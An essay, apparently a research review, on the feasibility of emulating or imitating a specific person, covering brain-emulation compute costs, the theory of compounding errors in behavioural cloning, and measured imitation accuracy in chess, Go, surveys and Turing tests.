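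| Synapses deleted | Memory | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Binder's starting figure of 2.7 petabytes is consistent with other sources. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron in a mouse, which would come to 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, before any allowance for long-term learning. They estimate that a whole mouse brain needs only about 0.1 petaflops ($10^{14}$ operations a second), whereas the Asimov Press essay gives 5 to 10 petaflops. The lower figure probably leaves out the synapses, which would explain a gap of this size. Schons, like Binder, estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but the agreement is partly luck, because Schons uses the simplest kind of neuron and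 chips that would have to work about seven times as fast as Binder's H100s.

The later steps are less certain. Two petabytes would actually fill 25,000 H100s, which together cost $50,000 an hour. Binder also concedes in an appendix that the variables for learning may need full precision. If no synapses were deleted, this would raise the total to 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works after losing half of its synapses. Deleting them could be especially harmful in an emulation that learns, because later experience might have strengthened a synapse that hardly matters today. Estimates of the number of synapses also range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At the top of that range, the middle case would need nearly 120,000 chips.

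Newer hardware, however, reduces the number of chips needed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 of them could store 2 petabytes, though each costs more to rent than an H100. Binder's estimate of $40,000 an hour is probably right to within a factor of about five, if modeling each neuron with five compartments is detailed enough.

Binder's limit on speed comes from the length of a step. The emulation moves forward 0.1 milliseconds at a time, and every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. At $N$ times human speed, a step may last only $100/N$ microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for exchanging spikes. At ten times, it lasts ten microseconds, less than the update alone takes. Spreading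 the brain over more chips would shorten the update but raise the hourly bill. At five times human speed, an hour of the emulated person's thinking costs $8,000, still 40 times what he assumes for a senior professional.

In the largest simulation so far, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired, so five minutes of brain activity could take about ten hours. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

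The Fudan simulation resembles a human brain in size but in little else. Its wiring is based on scans of one author's brain, divided into blocks three millimetres across that hold about two million neurons each on average. The scans showed roughly how densely different blocks connect, but the researchers had to guess which neuron connects to which. They gave each neuron fewer than 600 synapses on average, which Schons considers five to ten times too few, and modelled every neuron with simple integrate-and-fire equations. They then adjusted the network until its activity resembled the author's brain scans, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, though a match at that scale is little evidence that individual neurons behave like the author's.

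Binder's emulation would have about three and a half times as many synapses as the Fudan simulation, and more complicated neurons. To reach five times human speed, it would also have to run roughly 300 to 600 times as fast. Better chips would provide some of that speed. Binder also assumes that neurons fire about once a second, while those in the Fudan simulation fired 7 to 30 times a second, so his chips would have fewer messages to exchange. But some human cortical neurons average 10 to 20 spikes a second or more during a task. The published speed tests of event-driven simulation that he relies on also used only one chip each.

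## How far a person's behaviour can be learned from records of it

Training a model on records of a person avoids the microscopes and most of the computing that a brain emulation needs. But the records contain only part of what caused the person's behaviour, and small errors at each step of an imitation may add up to a large one over a thousand steps. Researchers have studied these problems mostly with robots, games and text.

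### Behavioural cloning step by step

The builders begin with records of a person at work, divided into runs. A run might be a day at a computer. At each step $t$, the record contains the situation $x_t$, which can include everything that happened earlier in the run, and the action $a_t$ that the person took. The builders choose a model, usually a neural network, that turns any situation into a probability for each possible action. With $n$ runs of $T$ steps each, training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

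$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid x_t^i)}$$

This sum is the log loss, and each term is the penalty for one step. If the person typed "sample", the penalty is 0.69 if the model had given that word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it had given it 0.01. With enough records, minimising the sum also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person and the imitation, at least in the kinds of situation on record. Developers pretrain language models the same way, with the next word or piece of a word as the action.

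After training, the model acts on its own. It draws an action from its probabilities, and the world's response becomes part of the next situation. Every situation in training followed from the person's own earlier actions, but each one now follows from the model's actions, including its mistakes, so the records may contain nothing like these new situations.

### How errors add up

Suppose an imitation does something the person wouldn't have done in 0.1 percent of its steps, and that these errors are independent. The chance that it gets through 1,000 steps without any deviation is

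$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

or 37 percent. Over 10,000 steps it is about 0.005 percent. If a step is one word, 10,000 words make a long research paper. To have an even chance of finishing one without a deviation, the imitation would need an error rate of about 0.007 percent.

Many deviations hardly matter, such as a different choice between two synonyms. The cost depends on what follows, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in the worst case it grows with the square of the number of steps. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it goes. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the imitation errs at step $t$ in the situations the person gets into, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these chances. Until its first error, the imitation is in exactly those situations, so the chance that the first error comes at step $t$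 is at most $\epsilon_t$. At worst, that step and all the later ones go wrong, which adds at most $T-t+1$ to the cost. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the imitation makes 0.1 errors per run on average. If each error spoiled only its own step, an average of 0.1 steps per run would be spoiled. The bound allows up to 10, or about 5 if errors are equally likely at every step.

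Mistakes compound this badly in some tasks. *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) describes a game in which a player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 in each round and presses one of two buttons. In the first round, the right button is the one that matches the picture. After that, the right button stays the same if the picture shows 0 and switches if it shows 1. A player who applies this rule to their own last answer and slips once will be wrong in every round until they slip again. At a slip rate of 0.1 percent, the player gives an average of 4.7 wrong answers in 100 rounds and 284 in 1,000.

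### Recovering from a mistake

A single error does much less damage if the imitation can recover from it. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the person takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the *imitation* gets into. If $u$ is 5, an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps adds at most 5 to the loss. For a typing error, $u$ is small, because the person would notice and correct it. If an imitation of a chemist throws away the only sample of a compound, $u$ may be close to $T$, and the bound is as bad as before.

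The imitation also has to be able to recover from mistakes, and records of a competent person may not show how. A careful driver hardly ever drifts towards the edge of the road, so the records contain few examples of steering back.

Ross and Bagnell's first remedies handed control over gradually from the expert to the learned policy. The later method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is simpler. The builders train an imitation on the person's records and let it act. The person then says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The builders add these answers to the earlier data, train again, and repeat. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting imitations does worse than the person by at most $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the chosen kind could achieve over all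 the situations collected. In their tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods on both a racing game, with a human expert, and Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. Michael Cohen's idea of calling in the household whenever the predictor is unsure works similarly.

DAgger suits driving better than it suits research. A driver can look at a picture of the road and say at once how they would steer. But suppose an imitation of a chemist has worked alone for three months, and its builders ask the chemist what to do next. The chemist can read the imitation's notes, but they haven't done the work themselves and can only give a newcomer's opinion. The builders wanted to know what the chemist would do after three months of the same work.

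### When long horizons carry no penalty

For more than a decade, many researchers took the quadratic penalty to be a basic weakness of behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the penalty can disappear if builders train with the log loss. The older analysis takes the error per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead examined how small the errors become when the imitator learns from runs as long as those it will have to perform.

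The log loss has an advantage here because the log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole run. Suppose a person always does the same thing in the same situation. The right policy gives that person's 10,000-step run a probability of 1, while a policy with a 0.1 percent chance of error at each step gives it a probability of about 0.000045. A single long run is enough to tell the two apart, so training can reject policies that would eventually depart from the person's behaviour.

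Let $R$ be the highest total score in a run and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. For a person who acts consistently in this way, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitation's expected score falls short of the person's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps in each run. With a million candidates, a top score of 1 and 95 percent confidence, about 14,000 runs bring the shortfall below 0.01, whether each run has 100 steps or 10,000. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't grow with the number of steps either.

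This is encouraging for imitating short tasks, but the formula counts whole runs. If a run is a month of someone's work, 14,000 runs would take nearly 1,200 years. The figure is a worst-case guarantee, so real learners may need much less data, but it also assumes only a million candidates, far fewer than a neural network can represent. Builders can cut one long record into many short runs, but the guarantee then covers behaviour only over the length of a short run.

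The result also assumes that the top score stays fixed as runs get longer, that the policy doesn't need to become more complex, and that one of the candidates matches the person exactly. In another experiment, the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Longer sequences required a more complex expert, and the imitation got worse with length. Imitating a person is probably more like this task than like imitating the walking figure, because months of work draw on more memory than minutes of work.

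People also vary in what they do. Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert acts partly at random and the top score grows with the length of the run, the number of runs needed to keep the loss below a fixed amount can grow with the square of the length. Consulting the expert doesn't help in that worst case.

It is even less likely that any candidate will match a person exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when none does. Training one step at a time can then multiply the mismatch by the number of steps. If the best available policy is off by 0.0001 on their measure of distance, training on 1,000-step runs may produce one that is off by about 0.1, ignoring constant factors. A method with unlimited computing power could avoid this. But under a standard cryptographic assumption,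 Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for a simplified class of models, no efficient method can stop the mismatch from growing with the number of steps.

Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous. An imitation that chooses words can pick exactly the word the person would have picked, but one that steers a car can only come close to the right angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon. This happens even in systems where disturbances die away on their own, and even when the expert is perfectly consistent and responds smoothly to small changes. (An error that grows by 5 percent a step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.)

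The proof uses two worlds, each with its own expert, that the learner can't tell apart from the records. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth and consistent policy that imitates well enough makes one of the two worlds unstable. More complicated policies can avoid this, for example by committing to several actions at once, and so can imitators whose records cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system is already unstable, no method that relies only on the expert's records avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

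An emulation that only types avoids most of this, but one that speaks or handles equipment may not. Builders can also round continuous actions to a fixed list of values. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), dividing the range into simple bins keeps the rounding error in use close to the error on the expert's own data, but some learned rounding schemes that look accurate on that data do much worse in use.

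Users may not want an emulation to copy the person's slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that has records of an expert who sometimes acts at random, and that must perform as well as the expert would without these slips. If a share $\eta$ of the actions are slips, the number of recorded runs the learner needs can grow by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a run. At 1 percent slips, that factor is about 3 for 100 steps and 24,000 for 1,000. If the learner can ask the expert about its own attempts, the number grows only as a power of $T$, even if the expert still slips. Records alone may therefore be enough to copy a tired chemist's work, mistakes included, but a poor way to learn how the same chemist would work when well rested.

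### What more records of the same kind leave out

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors mattered significantly only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. It mattered more whether the expert's actions depended on anything besides the current state. People's actions usually do, because people act on memories, moods and intentions that a record of their surroundings doesn't contain.

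In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found a simple case of this in recordings of people operating simulated robot arms. Their model predicted a person's next action best from the camera image of ten steps earlier. If the operators had been reacting only to what was in front of them, the newest image should have predicted it at least as well. They were probably reacting with a delay or carrying out a movement they had already decided on. This was easy to fix, since a policy that acted on old images did as well as one that planned several actions ahead, but a half-formed idea that someone has had for a month is much harder to recover from the record.

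Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measured what happens when an imitator has less information than its expert. Their experts controlled simulated walking bodies and had complete information about the body's state, while the imitators had only the last few camera images. In runs of 50 to 450 steps, the shortfall of behavioural cloning grew strongly with the length of the run, while DAgger's grew less.

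Their theory also suggests that hidden states will cause the most trouble when they change at random. If the hidden state changes predictably, the imitator can work it out from a long enough history, and the remaining gap doesn't grow with the horizon. If it changes at random at every step, the gap can grow with the horizon however much history the imitator has. By analogy, an imitation might work out someone's settled opinions from a few months of email, but it has much less chance of tracking what they overheard at lunch or how well they slept, and more email of the same kind won't help.

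An imitator can also confuse the causes of an action with things that accompany it. Suppose a driver who is braking in one video frame is still braking in the next 95 percent of the time, and one who isn't braking stays off the brake 99 percent of the time. A model that always repeats the previous action is right in about 98 percent of frames without using any information about the road, but if it were driving, it would never start to brake. Song and colleagues mention a related "latching effect", which arises because behavioural cloning uses the expert's past actions as clues.

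A similar thing can happen in text. Suppose a chemist smells each batch and, about once in fifty times, types that the batch is contaminated and throws it out. An imitation trained on the records can't smell, but it learns to type the sentence once in fifty times. It also learns that a batch is bad whenever the sentence appears, so it throws out good batches because of its own guesses. More records would only make it type the sentence at exactly the right rate. DAgger-style corrections could teach it not to treat its guesses as evidence, since the chemist would keep saying that the batch was fine. It would still need a sensor to know which batches are bad.

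Other gaps come from situations that never occurred. Two policies that agree in every recorded situation get the same log loss, however differently they would act elsewhere. Ten years of someone's office work may not show how they would respond to blackmail, and other people's records can show only how people in general tend to respond. Emulated researchers would also face conditions that nobody has experienced, such as thinking at a hundred times normal speed or working with a thousand copies of themselves. Cole Wyeth, who proposed training a network to imitate one person, concedes that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, since no one has lived that long and it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do. Brain emulation has an advantage, because an accurate model of the brain's parts should respond to a new situation as the brain would.

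Some thinking leaves no trace in the record. A mathematician may spend an afternoon trying six approaches in her head and then type one line. The record contains only a long silence followed by that line. To match it, the imitation has to either produce the line immediately or learn to do thinking that nobody demonstrated. Missing the five rejected approaches wouldn't make the imitation less accurate if they never affected anything she did. But if the chosen approach fails a month later, she will go back to the second-best idea from that afternoon, which the imitation may never have had. Asking her to think aloud would help, and the brain recordings that Wyeth wants to use might too, but both are new kinds of data.

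### Whether imitation can copy how a person learns

A researcher who spends six months on a problem learns things that nobody had recorded at the start. An imitation can replace that researcher only if it learns as they would. In 2025, Wyeth and Steven Byrnes, the critic of emulating brains without understanding them, argued at length about whether imitation learning could produce an imitation that learns this way.

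Byrnes accepted that learning from records could capture a snapshot of a person, but doubted that it could capture how the person figures out new things over weeks and months. He pointed out that language models trained only to predict text didn't change their weights (the network's adjustable numbers) when they worked something out. They could build on the text in front of them, but Byrnes considered this a poor substitute for changing the weights.

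Byrnes's main example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Training a network to copy AlphaZero's play at one moment is easy, but Byrnes thought it would be far harder to copy how AlphaZero improves. He proposed a test in which researchers train AlphaZero at chess up to a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level, and save versions of it along the way. They then train an ordinary neural network on the whole series, freeze its weights, and have it continue the series. Byrnes felt very strongly that the network couldn't reach 3500, a rating far above any human player's.

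Wyeth agreed at first that the claim was "certainly false". When Byrnes asked why a future imitator should do any better with human scientists, Wyeth answered that a *future* imitator could manage the chess task too, if it had the same chess simulator and could play about as many games. The writer Gwern argued that a language model could carry out AlphaZero's method for Go in its own text. The model would write out a board, the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each. It would then improve its estimates of the positions and update its weights to match. Byrnes didn't particularly disagree, because he had only meant that something has to update the weights, and Gwern's scheme does that.

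Byrnes argued that if builders attach some other learning method to an imitation, the result is no longer purely an imitation, and the reasons for trusting it may no longer hold. He gave the example of a Pac-Man program that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it then goes on learning from the game's score. Wyeth instead had in mind training that would only ever reward the system for matching the person, over longer and longer periods. Because people learn, the system would have to acquire a way of learning like theirs, which it would use to update itself as it ran.

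Byrnes restated the proposal, with Wyeth's agreement, as defining a large family of learning algorithms that includes human learning, then searching it for the one that matches a particular adult, Joe. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, and asked why, if it did, one wouldn't run a million copies of Joe at a hundred times his speed to work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that the copies might not stay faithful for long enough, and that they would probably be much less capable for their cost than other kinds of AI. Byrnes still thought that building a system that learns like a person would require reverse-engineering the brain.

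The chess test is strong evidence only against imitations with frozen weights, and Wyeth doesn't insist on those. His version seems coherent, but it needs a family of algorithms that includes something close to human learning, and nobody has written one down. It also needs enough examples of learning for it to select the right algorithm from that family. AlphaZero's builders can produce more examples by restarting it as often as they like, but ten years of records cover only 120 months of Joe's life, all different. Records of other people could show what human learners have in common, so an imitation that learns as people generally do looks more feasible than one that learns as Joe does.

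Wyeth also expects that someone will have to solve continual learning (learning that continues while a system is in use) before language models can become AGI. He thinks a good solution would probably work for imitations too. But whoever finds it could use it to build general AI without imitating anyone. Wyeth also concedes that language models might start improving themselves before faithful imitation is feasible.

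## How accurate today's imitations of people are

Chess provides the best measurements of learned imitation because strength and likeness to people are scored separately. A program's game results show its strength. To measure likeness, researchers give it a position from a real game and check whether it picks the move the player made. Lichess has published billions of games with the players' ratings. The board also shows most of the information a player had when choosing a move, while records of office work rarely show most of what a worker knew.

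IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 23 years before the release of Maia, the first program in the current line of work on predicting ordinary players' moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) reports a test of Maia on 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands. The test excluded openings, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, picked the human move 33 to 41 percent of the time, and the best version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, did so 46 percent of the time. Maia has the same kind of network as Leela, but a separate version was trained for each band on 12 million human games. Each version's highest accuracy, on the players it predicted best, was between 50.8 and 52.9 percent.

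Weakening the chess engine Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could look made it lose more games, but didn't make it play more like weaker humans. Among the versions of Stockfish, the strongest was the best at predicting even a fairly weak player's moves. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a program can beat a player long before it can pass for that player. The 23 years between Deep Blue and Maia exaggerate the difference in difficulty, though, because few people were working on imitation for most of that time.

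Maia-3 holds the current record for predicting human chess moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games, where it matched the human move 57.1 percent of the time. On the same positions, the original Maia scores 51.6 percent, the previous record holder 55.9 percent, and GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, 53.7 percent. Six years of work have added about five and a half points. Increasing model size brings diminishing gains. Going from 5 million parameters to 23 million added 1.2 points, and going to 79 million added another 0.5. The same network design also made the chess engine Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, so in this case one advance improved both imitation of humans and playing strength.

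### Why the match rate can't reach 100 percent

A player who meets the same position twice may play two different moves, as Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess* points out. No predictor can be right both times unless it knows what changed. Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a player chooses move $a$ in position $x$. The best possible predictor always names the likeliest move, so its match rate in that position is

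$$\max_a \, p(a \mid x)$$

A perfect imitation does something else. It plays each move as often as the player does, and agrees with any one recorded move with probability

$$\sum_a p(a \mid x)^2$$

The player from the earlier example chooses among three good moves 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time. On this test, a predictor that knows only the player's favourite move would score 70 percent, while a perfect imitation would score 54 percent.

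The highest possible accuracy in predicting chess players' moves is unknown, because almost every position after the opening occurs only once, so nobody can count how often a player would repeat a move. Maia-3's 57.1 percent could be close to that maximum if players are inconsistent, or well below it if they are consistent.

Predictions for the strongest players, at least, could still be improved. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most likely in each position, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to combine Maia-3's predictions with Stockfish's evaluations. For people rated above 3000 in fast games, the match rate rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. Most of the benefit came from Stockfish, since a version trained without its evaluations improved the log loss by only about half a percent. Stockfish helped most where Maia-3's top move had a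 tactical refutation that the player had avoided.

These players had apparently calculated a few moves ahead, and a network trained only on their moves couldn't reproduce the calculation. This is good evidence for part of Yudkowsky's argument, that imitating an expert takes the expert's abilities as well as knowledge of their habits. It doesn't show that the imitator needs *greater* abilities than the expert. Stockfish is far stronger than any person, but a weaker search might have been enough. The group also had only 105 people. Carlson first had to remove accounts marked as bots or flagged for breaking the rules. These supplied 76 to 98 percent of the raw data at that level, so a model trained on the unfiltered data would mostly have imitated computers.

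### Fitting one player

Maia and Maia-3 predict what players of a given rating tend to do. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, continued Maia's training on the games of one person at a time, for 400 people. On average the match rate rose by 4 to 5 points over the best general version. The gain depended heavily on how much the person had played:

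| Games by the player | Best general Maia | Maia fitted to the player | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

The model fitted to 1,000 of a player's games was worse than the general one, probably because it learned chance patterns in those games rather than the player's habits. Fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take a typical person about 1,000 hours.

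*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that needs far less data. A model is first trained on a varied set of people with long playing histories. For a newcomer, a second network picks out the most similar of these people. The model starts from the numbers that describe that person's style and adjusts them to the newcomer's games. Twenty games raised the match rate from 51.4 to 53.2 percent, the same 1.8-point gain that the older method got from 5,000 games. This confirms that other people's records can make up for much of the missing data about one person. But the gain is less than half of what the older method got from 20,000 games or more.

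Knowing who is playing adds little information beyond the position and the player's rating. Among the very strong players Carlson studied, a description of the individual's style added 0.2 points.

Fitting models to individual top chess players has barely made the models more accurate. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted an earlier Maia to 16 famous players, including Fischer and Kasparov, and the average match rate rose from 45.0 to 45.5 percent. This may be partly because top players resemble each other. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on ten grandmasters and describe the players' styles as largely overlapping.

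Sogliuzzo and colleagues think the match rate is partly to blame because it penalises natural variation, and they propose comparing the overall pattern of a player's moves instead. Their measure runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1. Two samples of the same player's games differ by at most 0.069, and two different players differ by at least 0.101. The fitted model's average difference was 0.141. Letting it look ahead before moving reduced the difference to 0.101, but the match rate fell sharply to 26.3 percent.

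By the researchers' own measure, the best imitation is on average about as far from its target as the two most similar players are from each other. The imitation has an advantage over a rival player in this comparison, because it chooses moves in positions from the target's own games. The researchers also warn that looking ahead may only smooth out the pattern without capturing anyone's style.

### Recognising a player and playing as one

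A model that predicts little more than half of a chess player's moves can still be used to identify that player almost every time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran each of their 400 player models on 100 games by one unnamed player and chose the model that predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the right player 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent when they used only the player's serious mistakes. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, used a different method to identify players from 100 games in a pool of 47,864, and were right 94.4 percent of the time. Their model of each player matched only 45 to 69 percent of that player's moves.

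Recognition is easier because small differences add up, as they did for the judge of the 40-move game. Suppose a model predicts 55 percent of its own player's moves correctly, while a model of somebody else predicts 50 percent of them. That difference is almost useless on a single move, but a hundred games might contain 3,000 moves by the player, on which the right model scores about 1,650 and a wrong one about 1,500. If chance affects the two scores independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 39, so a wrong model scores higher only about once in 19,000 tries. Even though the right model mispredicts 45 percent of the moves, the chance that any of 399 wrong models beats it is about 2 percent, which happens to agree with the experiment.

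Most of what makes a chess player easy to recognise is in the opening, where people repeat themselves, but this is also the least interesting part of their play to copy. Given ten games, the 400 models identified the right player 86 percent of the time when they could use every move, but only 11 percent of the time when the first 30 moves of each game (15 by each side) were left out. That is still far better than random guessing, which would be right once in 400 times.

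### The Go network

In July 2024, when Go programs were already far better than any professional, the KataGo project released a network trained to imitate human players. It can predict moves for amateurs of any rank, or for professionals of any year from 1800 to 2023. A user can therefore have it imitate a typical professional from the time of Shusaku, a 19th-century player, but this falls far short of imitating Shusaku himself.

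*Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) tested the Go network KataGo HumanSL on amateur games. It matched 40 percent of moves by players at 16 kyu, a beginner's rank, and 56 percent at 9 dan, the highest amateur rank. It also matched about 56 percent of professionals' moves. These figures are close to those for chess, although a Go player usually has many more legal moves to choose from.

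The same experiments show that an imitation can do well move by move and still play whole games unlike the people it imitates. The researchers set the network to three amateur ranks and had it play 200 games at each against an ordinary program of about the same strength. An accurate imitation should win about half. When the network always played the move it rated most likely, it won 82.5, 97.5 and 96 percent of its games at the three ranks. When it picked moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities, it won 28, 38.5 and 24.5 percent.

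Always playing the most likely move makes the network too strong because it works like a majority vote. If six players in ten find the winning move and four miss it, the network plays it every time. Choosing moves at random according to the network's probabilities would be exactly right if those probabilities were accurate, but Hsueh and Ikeda suspect that the network gives terrible moves slightly too much weight. One such move can lose the game, and a player makes over a hundred moves, so this looks like a case of errors growing with the horizon. They brought the results close to 50 percent by making likely moves slightly more likely, but had to find the right amount for each rank by trial and error.

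The network also missed people's tendency to reply close to the opponent's last move, which is strongest in weak players. Its moves were much further away, probably because its input leaves out the previous few positions and so doesn't show which stone the opponent has just placed. A simple rule that favoured nearby moves raised the match rate from 40 to 47 percent for 16-kyu players and by 1.5 points for the strongest amateurs. In chess, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that including the last twelve moves in Maia's input added about 3 points.

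As in chess, the network is weakest where people calculate. KataGo's release notes compare its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading". When Carlson added search to the network, its log loss improved by about 2 percent for professionals and not at all for amateurs. The improvement was about the same for 2014–15 games as for 2025 games, so professionals' habit of studying with computers probably doesn't explain it.

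### Survey answers and laboratory choices

Unlike chess players' records, surveys let researchers measure how often people agree with themselves by asking the same question twice.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of imitations of particular people. Each digital twin was a language model given one person's answers to several hundred earlier questions and asked to answer new ones as that person would. Across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2 on average. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. Detailed information about each person helped to predict who would score higher than whom, but did little to improve predictions of exact answers or of the group's average.

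An earlier study looks much more favourable. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The model predicted how the interviewee would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its predictions matched the interviewee's answers about 69 percent of the time. When the interviewees retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result of 85 percent. In economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, the comparable figure was 66 percent.

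The two results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose 80 percent of people answer yes to a question. A program that says yes for everybody is right 80 percent of the time, but knows nothing about any individual, and its answers have no correlation with theirs. Agreement rates give credit for knowing what most people think, while a correlation across people counts only the differences between them. In the study by Park and colleagues, models that knew only a person's age, sex, race and politics already scored 71 percent on the scale where the interviews brought 85. The interviews therefore did add something real about individuals, but most of the score didn't depend on them. (A correlation of 0.2 should be judged a little less harshly than it sounds, because people's own inconsistency keeps even a perfect twin below 1.)

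Language models predict groups much better than individuals. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so success with groups is weak evidence that a model could stand in for one person.

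Centaur is a model meant to predict human choices across psychology. Binz and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) built it by further training a Meta language model on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments. For people whose data wasn't used in training, it predicted the next choice better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment.

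Critics doubted that Centaur behaves like a person outside the prediction test. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, where people manage about seven. In the prediction test, Centaur sees everything the real person has chosen so far, so its own mistakes can't compound. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let it work through experiments by itself and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

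### Passing for a person in conversation

Language models can now pass for a person in a short typed conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was which. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, so they were right only 27 percent of the time, well under Turing's limit of 70 percent.

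This result depended on a prompt that told the model to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, the model passed for human in only 36 percent of conversations. The person was invented, so the interrogators had nobody real to compare the model with. The test shows that a model can imitate *somebody* for five minutes, which is the easiest grade of fidelity set out at the beginning.

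An older experiment comes closer to the personalised test that Sandberg and Bostrom describe. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the writings of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, then showed readers his answer to each one mixed in with four from the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked out the real answer 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. People without a background in philosophy did hardly better than chance. The model was weak by today's standards, so a current one would probably fool more of the experts. But the test covered only answers a few sentences long, on subjects about which Dennett had already published his views.

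### Days of work

These tests cover different amounts of behaviour. The survey studies score single answers, and most of the chess and Go figures score single moves in positions from games between people. The Turing test lasts five minutes. Of these tests, only the Go games and Centaur's unaided runs required an imitation to continue from many of its own earlier choices, and in both cases it drifted away from human behaviour.

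No published study appears to have tested whether a model can imitate a particular researcher's work over several days. Tests of AI systems on research tasks don't measure this, because they score only results, and a system can get good results by working in a way no human researcher would.

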